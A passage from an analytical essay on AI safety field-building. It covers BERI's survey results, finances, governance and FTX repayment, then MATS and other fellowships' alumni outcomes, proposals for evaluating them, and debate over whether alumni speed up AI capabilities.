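| The project would have happened, but more slowly or with more work | 54% |
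| BERI made the project slower or more difficult | 1% |

If the answers to the first two questions did not overlap, about 11 per cent of projects would have gone ahead just as well without BERI. Only 23 people answered the question behind the 1 per cent figure. One thought BERI had hindered 20 per cent of their projects, and the other 22 said zero.

These results are impressive, and the written comments are consistent with them. Several people praised their contact's speed, and one doubted that they could have set up their organization without BERI. Another said its advice was "generally 90% good", but they should sometimes have followed their own intuition. The results also suggest that BERI saved people time more often than it was the reason a project existed.

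The averages are much less precise than they look. BERI ran the survey itself and mostly chose people it had recently helped, 47 of them in 2021. People who had stopped using BERI, perhaps because it had disappointed them, therefore had less chance to reply. Respondents also presumably wanted to keep getting BERI's free services, although anonymity would have made it easier to complain.

More than half of those asked did not answer. If none of their projects had depended on BERI, the 35 per cent would fall to about 17 per cent (35 × 28 / 58). This assumption is deliberately harsh, since busy academics ignore many surveys they have no strong feelings about.

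BERI also pointed out that its calculation treats every respondent as if they had the same number of projects. If one professor had a single project that depended entirely on BERI and another had nine that did not need it, the average of their answers would be 50 per cent, although only one project in ten depended on BERI. The survey also does not distinguish between a new organization and a small purchase if the respondent counted both as projects.

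The people who answered also had to imagine what their university would have done. A professor who has given up asking the purchasing office for help may be wrong about how it would respond now. Records of hours saved and requests refused would be better evidence. In 2017 BERI planned to keep such records but share them only with funders, in confidence, so funders may know more about its effects than the public does.

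### Income, spending and staff

BERI received $6.86 million in 2022 and spent $3.43 million, according to its tax filing. It ended the year with $5.08 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes or periods, and only $725,000 that it could use freely. Someone who looked only at the combined total could wrongly conclude that BERI did not need donations for its own staff.

The spending was spread across many kinds of costs:

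| Spending in 2022 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside services, except law and accounting | $1,018,204 | 30% |
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $948,456 | 28% |
| Grants to organizations and individuals | $515,920 | 15% |
| Travel | $323,968 | 9% |
| Conferences and meetings | $147,659 | 4% |
| Information technology | $144,988 | 4% |
| Premises | $108,768 | 3% |
| Everything else | $226,731 | 7% |

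The largest item is probably mostly payments to contractors, since BERI hires people for short jobs. BERI also owned property and equipment worth $389,000, a surprising amount for a charity with a fully remote team. CHAI's computing cluster may account for some of it.

Most of BERI's 17 employees in 2022 worked inside the research groups rather than running the charity. A senior policy analyst earned about $180,000 and a machine learning engineer about $138,000, while Bernath, the executive director, earned about $116,000. The 2023 figures on the website Lucido include engineers paid $182,000 and $151,000, as well as two co-directors of MATS.

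In 2023 the engineers were paid at least $150,000, compared with the $100,000 that one professor could offer through a university. The drawback is that people in the same group are paid unequally, which university pay grades are meant to prevent.

BERI's income seems to have fallen more recently. Grantable, a site that compiles American tax filings, lists $5.7 million in grants to BERI in 2022, $6.4 million in 2023 and $4.5 million in 2024. The 2024 figure may still rise, because filings appear late. The list covers only donors that report their grants in these filings, so it is an incomplete record of BERI's income.

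BERI publishes a lot about its finances for a small charity. By summer 2025, its *Transparency* page offered annual reports and audited accounts for 2020 through 2023, as well as its bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, gave BERI full marks for having an audit committee and making no loans to its officers in 2024. These checks mainly test whether BERI has suitable procedures and do not measure how well it serves researchers.

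### One or two people at the centre

BERI's small size lets it make decisions quickly, but also makes it dependent on very few people. Until 2023 Bernath was its only full-time core employee, although the charity was by then handling millions of dollars a year. His two fellow board members were volunteers. One reported working an hour a week, and the other half an hour.

BERI advertised for a deputy director in July 2022, and Cooper started about nine months later. If Bernath had fallen ill in between, the groups would have had no obvious person to approve a contract or answer an urgent request. The employees inside the groups had other jobs and could not easily have replaced him.

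Cooper's arrival doubled the core staff, but BERI then took on many more groups. She spent 35 per cent of her time on direct support, which is 14 hours of a 40-hour week, or about 23 minutes for each of 37 groups. Bernath helped too, and some groups probably needed nothing in a typical week, but a few large requests at once could still have caused delays.

BERI has responded mainly by hiring. In October 2024 Cooper was looking for a new deputy, which she described as only the second core hire in five years. She expected the deputy to spend 30 to 40 per cent of their time on direct support, about the same share as she had. Two people can cover for each other's absences, but they cannot easily separate all the duties that a larger charity would, such as approving and recording payments.

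### A few donors and a shared founder

By July 2022, BERI had received roughly $17 million, just over half of it from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to a post on the EA Forum. If Tallinn had stopped giving, BERI would have had to cut its services or quickly find another large donor.

The tax filings show this dependence only partly. Grantable records $19.6 million from nine funders between 2020 and 2024, about two thirds of it from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation holds money for other donors, who advise it on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an account there, so some of this money probably came from Tallinn. BERI names donors on its website only with their permission and reports the other donations as a single total for each year.

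In its 2026 round, the fund recommended $549,000 for BERI's general support, of which $328,000 was to come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $221,000 from Tallinn. This makes BERI less dependent on Tallinn, but Moskovitz is not really a new donor to BERI, because he already finances many of Coefficient Giving's grants through Good Ventures.

BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also share a founder. Critch established the fund with Tallinn's support and helped design how it assesses applications, and he is still BERI's volunteer president. The fund's other early adviser had also sat on BERI's board. This is a conflict of interest, because people responsible for BERI had influence over a fund that gives it money.

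Bernath has said he never took part in the fund's operations or assessments, and that doing so would have been a major conflict of interest because BERI received so much from it. The other adviser also left BERI's board, and Jess Riedel, a physicist, replaced him. The fund now relies on a group of independent assessors whose membership changes regularly. These arrangements make it harder for anyone to favour BERI directly, but assessors may still think well of a charity whose president designed the process they use. It would help if the fund stated, with each grant to BERI, whether Critch had any part in the decision.

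BERI's help for CHAI raises a milder version of the same problem. Critch, BERI's founder, worked at CHAI, which received BERI's earliest help, so he had an interest in BERI serving it well. But CHAI did need the help, and Open Philanthropy, which knew about the relationship between the two organizations, thought that need worth paying for. BERI has since added dozens of groups where Critch does not work.

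### Researchers who leave their university

BERI designed its services for people at universities, which can leave researchers without help when they most need it. One respondent to the 2022 survey no longer qualified for BERI's operational support after leaving an organization, and had to move their operations elsewhere. They would have liked to stay with BERI, or at least to have had help for longer.

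BERI could reasonably limit its support for former collaborators, because its donors paid for services that fill gaps in university administration and a small team could not promise to support everyone indefinitely. But someone who leaves a university loses its payroll, accounts and legal advice all at once. A transition period of a few months would cost BERI little if the person had only a few contracts to move.

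BERI's wider use of fiscal sponsorship may now solve this problem for some people. A researcher who leaves with a project and a donor could ask BERI to sponsor the project. This would not help someone who had relied on free services and had no money to bring. BERI also has to agree, so a researcher planning to leave should ask before giving notice.

### Returning the FTX money

BERI also had to deal with the collapse of a donor. The FTX Future Fund had given it $100,000 by July 2022. That November, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave generously to effective altruism, went bankrupt. The managers of the bankrupt company, known as its estate, then tried to recover donations to repay customers and other creditors.

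In February 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. If it received nothing from FTX after July 2022, it repaid $100,000, or about 14 per cent of the unrestricted money it held at the end of 2022. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought returning the funds was right both ethically and strategically.

Not every charity repaid all the FTX money it received. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund. The estate proposed that each charity repay half, less legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024. Together, the two were due to return most of the grant, so BERI's settlement was less unusual than GiveWell's share alone might suggest.

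BERI might have avoided paying anything. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate's lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in. But the report also mentions many people with grants of under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money back, so $100,000 was probably not small enough to be safe. The estate had already collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court.

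The estate's deadline to sue grantees passed in November 2024, nine months after BERI's announcement, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A charity that delayed until then might have kept its grant. But in February BERI could not have known whether the estate would sue or ask for more time, and a lawsuit would have been a heavy burden for a core staff of two. BERI also had a moral reason to pay, since FTX's customers had lost money and had a better claim to the grant money than BERI did.

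## What is known about where participants end up

BERI could ask professors within a year or two what its help had changed, but a fellowship's effect on a career takes longer to appear. The most detailed figures come from MATS, the alignment programme that began at SERI, but they are an imperfect guide to the other fellowships because MATS takes people who are further along. MATS reported in 2023 that 10 per cent of its scholars were undergraduates, compared with more than 60 per cent at Cambridge the year before.

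### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 people (46 per cent) replied. About 49 per cent of respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Together these groups make up 78 per cent, but the independent researchers may include both people with good grants and people living on savings while they apply for jobs. One respondent (1.4 per cent) worked on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful.

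A reply rate of 46 per cent implies about 157 alumni (72 / 0.46). MATS therefore knew of about 56 people working on alignment (78 per cent of 72) and had no answer from the other 85. The share for all alumni depends on what one assumes about those 85:

| Assumption about those who did not reply | Share of all alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| None of them work on alignment | 36% |
| They are half as likely to as those who replied | 57% |
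| They are just as likely to | 78% |
| All of them do | 90% |

The first and last rows are implausible extremes. I would guess the true figure was somewhat below 78 per cent, because people who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form. If only jobs and internships count, the possible range is 22 to 76 per cent.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses the survey and gives results by cohort for 106 of them. Combining the cohorts gives about 95 per cent working at an AI safety organization and about 81 per cent at a "frontier lab", so most people must be in both categories. In the accompanying text, however, the first figure is 50 to 80 per cent or more. The categories are too poorly defined for either percentage to be much use. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were also more likely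 to reply, so the results are best treated as an upper bound.

All ten respondents from the fifth cohort had published something since MATS, compared with only a third of those from the most recent cohort. Research takes time to publish, so a newer programme will look worse than an older one if a donor compares their publications on the same date.

Respondents also chose the ways MATS had helped them. The most common was research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The last three matter for the argument about jobs below, because they can help one applicant get a job over another without adding anyone to the field.

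Two other MATS figures are less informative than they look. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61 per cent of 36 scholars were working full time on AI safety within five months and 22 per cent were doing some related work. But these scholars had been selected twice, first for MATS and then for an extension. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS claimed that about 80 per cent of its alumni, out of 446 fellows, worked in AI safety or security, but it did not explain how it arrived at that figure.

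In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advert from September, MATS says that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be".

### Careers from public profiles

Looking alumni up avoids the problem of them ignoring surveys. Clay went through his 647 profiles manually, using AI tools to extract some of the data. He judged who counted as working in AI safety without a formal definition, and said he was "eyeballing it a bit". He thought the share who stayed in the field was similar to MATS's own figure, but asked people to treat it as a rough indication.

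His results on movement between fellowships are firmer, because they need less judgement:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA looks like an early step, since twice as many of its fellows did another fellowship afterwards as had done one before. At MATS, more fellows had done another fellowship before than did one afterwards. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between ERA and GovAI. The difference between ERA and Pivotal is too small to mean much, with 17 people in one case and 10 in the other.

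Participants who do a second fellowship may be taking the next step in a planned career change, as one reader of Clay's post suggested, or they may be unable to find a job. A programme that counts second fellowships as "working in AI safety" will report better results than one that counts only permanent jobs.

Clay also had data on only 67 alumni, while Pivotal counted 129 in April 2026. Some of the missing alumni may have taken part after he collected the data, but those who left for other careers are probably harder to recognize as former fellows.

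### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 training programmes publish about their results. These included MATS, ERA, SPAR and Pathfinder, but not SERI, Pivotal or XLab. None had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

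BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million, claims that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. It does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to pay for an outside assessment and publish all of it. That assessment, Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, was not fully independent. It discloses that the directors of their firm, including Yagudin, had attended the camp.

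The auditor concluded that the organizations with the most money shared the fewest details. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, thought the camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while richer programmes didn't need to. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. The funder may know much more than the public, but applicants and other donors can't check its reasoning. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal review, but doubted that anyone could easily hire one.

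The audit quickly led ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and costs but no comparison group, which ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort.

### Would they have got there anyway?

A donor needs to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. ERA's 2023 fellowship cost about £27,600 per fellow. If it raised the share of fellows who end up in the field by 20 percentage points, each additional researcher would have cost £138,000 (27,600 / 0.2). If it raised the share by only 5 points, each would have cost £552,000, but the alumni page could look the same in both cases.

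There is good reason to suspect that many fellows would have entered the field anyway. They had heard of AI safety, cared enough to apply and beaten most other applicants, all of which also helps in getting a job. When MATS asked its scholars in winter 2023–24 what they would otherwise have been doing, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said the same research with a mentor.

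About a third of the MATS alumni in another survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor saw this as a sign that they were already committed. That is plausible for some, but others said they had savings or a job to go back to, and MATS also gave them housing and food.

Kidd is less optimistic about what applicants would do without such programmes. He writes that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better, and that if the programmes didn't exist, they would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. This is good evidence that fellows lack a better offer when they apply, but some would probably have found one a year later.

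He also says that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster. In the alumni survey, 10 per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. The survey also found that 78 per cent thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS, but this result is harder to use because "possibly" commits a respondent to very little.

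Participants' own accounts can show whether a program brought someone into the field, sped them up or helped them start an organization, effects that a single percentage can combine. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and says the organization would not exist without MATS. But he had planned to work on AI safety since someone handed him a book about it in his first week at university in 2015, so MATS probably added an organization to the field but not a person. Catherine Brewer, an early Cambridge fellow who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, applied because someone in Oxford's effective altruism group told her to. She thinks people at the Cambridge fellowship sped her up by perhaps six months, and she found her later GovAI fellowship even more useful. The Oxford group and both fellowships could each count her as a success, so a donor who added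 up their claims would count her three times.

When a programme helps a fellow get a job, someone else might have filled that job otherwise. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organizations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6 per cent, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, includes only public adverts and leaves out the large AI companies. Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed the field's talent shortages, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programmes in 2026. If most of them compete for the same few junior jobs, a programme can have an excellent placement rate while adding almost nobody to the field.

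One commenter replied that fellowships save employers the trouble of assessing hundreds of strangers. That is a real benefit, and one could estimate it by asking employers what they would have spent. When hiring, employers could also answer the more basic question of who the next candidate was and how much worse that person would have been.

### Following the people who just missed

The easiest way to improve the evidence would be to find out what happened to applicants who nearly got in. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), about 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last stage, about 120 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. A researcher could compare how many of the lowest-ranked fellows and how many of the waitlisted applicants were working in the field 18 months later.

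This is fair only if the two groups were about equally promising, and the evidence suggests they often are. Across three earlier cohorts, applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave. A programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. These results may understate how useful the scores are, because only admitted fellows have ratings, and any score looks less useful when everyone in the sample has a high one. The scores did identify very weak applicants well.

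A more careful version, regression discontinuity, uses the whole range of application scores. If the share of people who enter the field rises smoothly with their score and then jumps at the cut-off, the jump is an estimate of the programme's effect. MATS mentors rank their own applicants, so there is no single cut-off, and a researcher would have to compare applicants separately for each mentor.

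Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) used this design to study a similar programme, early-career research grants in the Netherlands. Applicants just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it. Part of the gap arose because those who narrowly missed out later applied for fewer grants. A fellowship could likewise look effective partly because rejection discouraged the comparison group.

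Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee (2018) studied Start-Up Chile, which supports new companies. Money and office space alone had no detectable effect, but adding business training did. A similar result for research fellowships would suggest that stipends and office space matter less than mentoring.

Admitting applicants by lottery would show a programme's effect most clearly. If a programme had 15 places left and 30 applicants it rated equally, it could draw lots for the places, and any later difference between the two groups too large to be chance would be due to the programme. Kidd objected to randomizing admission at MATS. He said that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the best mentors will not work with anyone they consider second best. He also thought there might be only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so MATS could not accept a weaker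 cohort or wait 6 to 18 months for results.

This is a strong objection to a lottery for every place, but a weaker one to a lottery for only the last few places, where mentors have no clear preference. As the auditor pointed out, it does not apply to looking up past applicants, which would change nothing for any cohort.

A member of ML4Good's team raised the separate problem that a study of people near the cut-off would never include the top participants. In this person's experience, the top three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the rest combined. Another commenter worried that leaving them out could understate a programme's effect. The auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. None of the three had data. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 would still need to know about the people near the cut-off.

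Applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS may join ERA or Pivotal instead. Comparing them with MATS participants would therefore show how much better MATS is than the next-best option. That is useful for choosing between programmes, but it would understate their combined effect.

### What one study would take

Suppose that 50 per cent of near-miss applicants work full time on AI safety 18 months later, and that MATS raises this to 70 per cent. For the usual standards in social science (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

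n = 7.84 × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

If the researcher can't trace a fifth of the people in the study, each group has to start with 114. Two rounds the size of summer 2026 would supply 126 people from the waiting lists, which is enough. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, would take about 385 people in each group. A regression discontinuity typically needs around three times as many people as a lottery to detect the same effect, so the auditor proposed pooling several programmes. ERA could run the lottery alone, but with 15 places to draw for in each round, it would need eight rounds, or four years.

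The work would cost roughly $44,000 to $55,000, less than ERA spent on two fellows in 2023. Three months of an impact analyst's time would cost $35,000 to $46,000 before benefits, based on the $140,000 to $185,000 a year that MATS advertised for that job. Paying 182 people $50 each to answer a short survey would add $9,100.

Much of the data already exists. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, another of the MATS analyses, links applications to later publications for about 50 to 80 fellows in each of four cohorts, so the main addition would be data on applicants who did not get in. A programme would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way. It should also publish its definition of success before anyone looks at the results, so that it cannot choose the most flattering definition afterwards.

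### Why funders continue

Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work gave away over $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a member of the team who earlier chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, defends the spending in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She argues that a researcher who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field, and then goes back to her own work, nearly doubles what she contributes over her life. This works only if people's careers are fairly easy to influence, and Bergal thinks they are.

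Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each listed the four most important influences on their career, without a list of options, and 60 per cent named at least one programme or organization that her team was funding. University groups came first (25 per cent), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20 per cent) and effective altruism conferences (12 per cent). Only six people named MATS. The summer fellowships at Stanford, at Cambridge and in Switzerland are not on the published list, which includes anything with five or more mentions. The survey mainly reflects the years 2020 to 2022, when these fellowships were very new.

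Bergal acknowledges that her team found some respondents through organizations it funds, and that people may have mentioned those organizations because their funder was asking. I think a larger problem is that the survey started with people who were already in or near the field. If 82 of them credit a university group, the total number of students who joined such groups could be 100 or 10,000. A survey of this kind can identify programmes that mattered to successful people, but it cannot measure any programme's success rate.

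80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the same survey to argue that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment, though it acknowledges that advances in AI caused some of the growth. 80,000 Hours is one of the organizations the respondents named, and Coefficient Giving funds it.

The better argument for continuing is that if one cohort in ten produces an organization like Apollo, a funder may reasonably pay for the other nine. Waiting for a perfect study also has drawbacks. Bergal says that some people do useful work within a year of first getting involved, so the programmes could be useful even if powerful AI arrives soon. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, notes that a rule against working on MATS in its early days would have been a mistake. These arguments support funding programmes before the evidence is in, but they don't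 justify skipping $50,000 studies when the programmes cost tens of millions.

### Alumni who speed up AI

The most serious objection is that some alumni may do harm. A programme that teaches people about AI and introduces them to AI companies may also help those companies build more powerful systems sooner. Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of the fellows in his dataset, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. One reader called the exact breakdown by company and type of job the critical unanswered question.

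In 2023 MATS replied that most of its scholars were already studying machine learning or a related subject and would have worked in AI anyway. It paid less than an industry internship, partly to deter people who were not interested in safety. It also thought that adding one typical scholar to safety work would offset adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because safety was more neglected and much capabilities work was pointless. On that view, the alumni working on safety would outweigh a few who took capabilities jobs.

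If MATS argues that participants who now work on capabilities would have worked in AI anyway, it must also accept that some participants who now work in safety would probably have done so anyway.

The reported ratio of safety to capabilities jobs has also fallen. In the 2024 survey, about 35 people had safety jobs or internships for each one in capabilities. Someone from MATS, commenting on Bergal's essay, gave a ratio of 8 to 1 from records that follow alumni over time. Alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, the definitions may differ, or people who had gone into capabilities may have been less willing to answer the survey. The commenter was not worried, and now thought that one safety researcher might offset 100 capabilities researchers.

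With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the programme does more good than harm as long as each safety researcher offsets more than an eighth of the harm done by a capabilities researcher. MATS's estimates of that fraction are far higher, but they are guesses. Someone who thinks a capabilities researcher does ten times as much harm as a safety researcher does good would conclude that the programme makes things worse. The calculation also depends on safety research not adding to the risk. Another commenter argued that making today's models more reliable could help companies deploy stronger ones before anyone knows how to control them, in which case some of the eight safety researchers should be counted as doing harm.

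A broader version of the objection is that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew partly out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. Bergal answered that if those efforts are blamed for the companies, they should also be credited for the movement that worries about catastrophe. She doubted that they had sped up AI enough to take away much of the time the world has to prepare. She also expects the effect to be much smaller now, because so much money and talent is going into AI for other reasons. That last point seems right for a ten-week student fellowship, which is very small compared with the industry's own recruitment.

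Habryka, another participant in the discussion, thought it plausible but not obvious that the overall effect had been negative. He would judge each programme by the incentives its participants face afterwards, that is, whether they end up in places that reward building more powerful AI or in positions where their main job is to help other people understand what is happening. By that test, a programme should report how many alumni went to AI companies separately from how many "work in AI safety".
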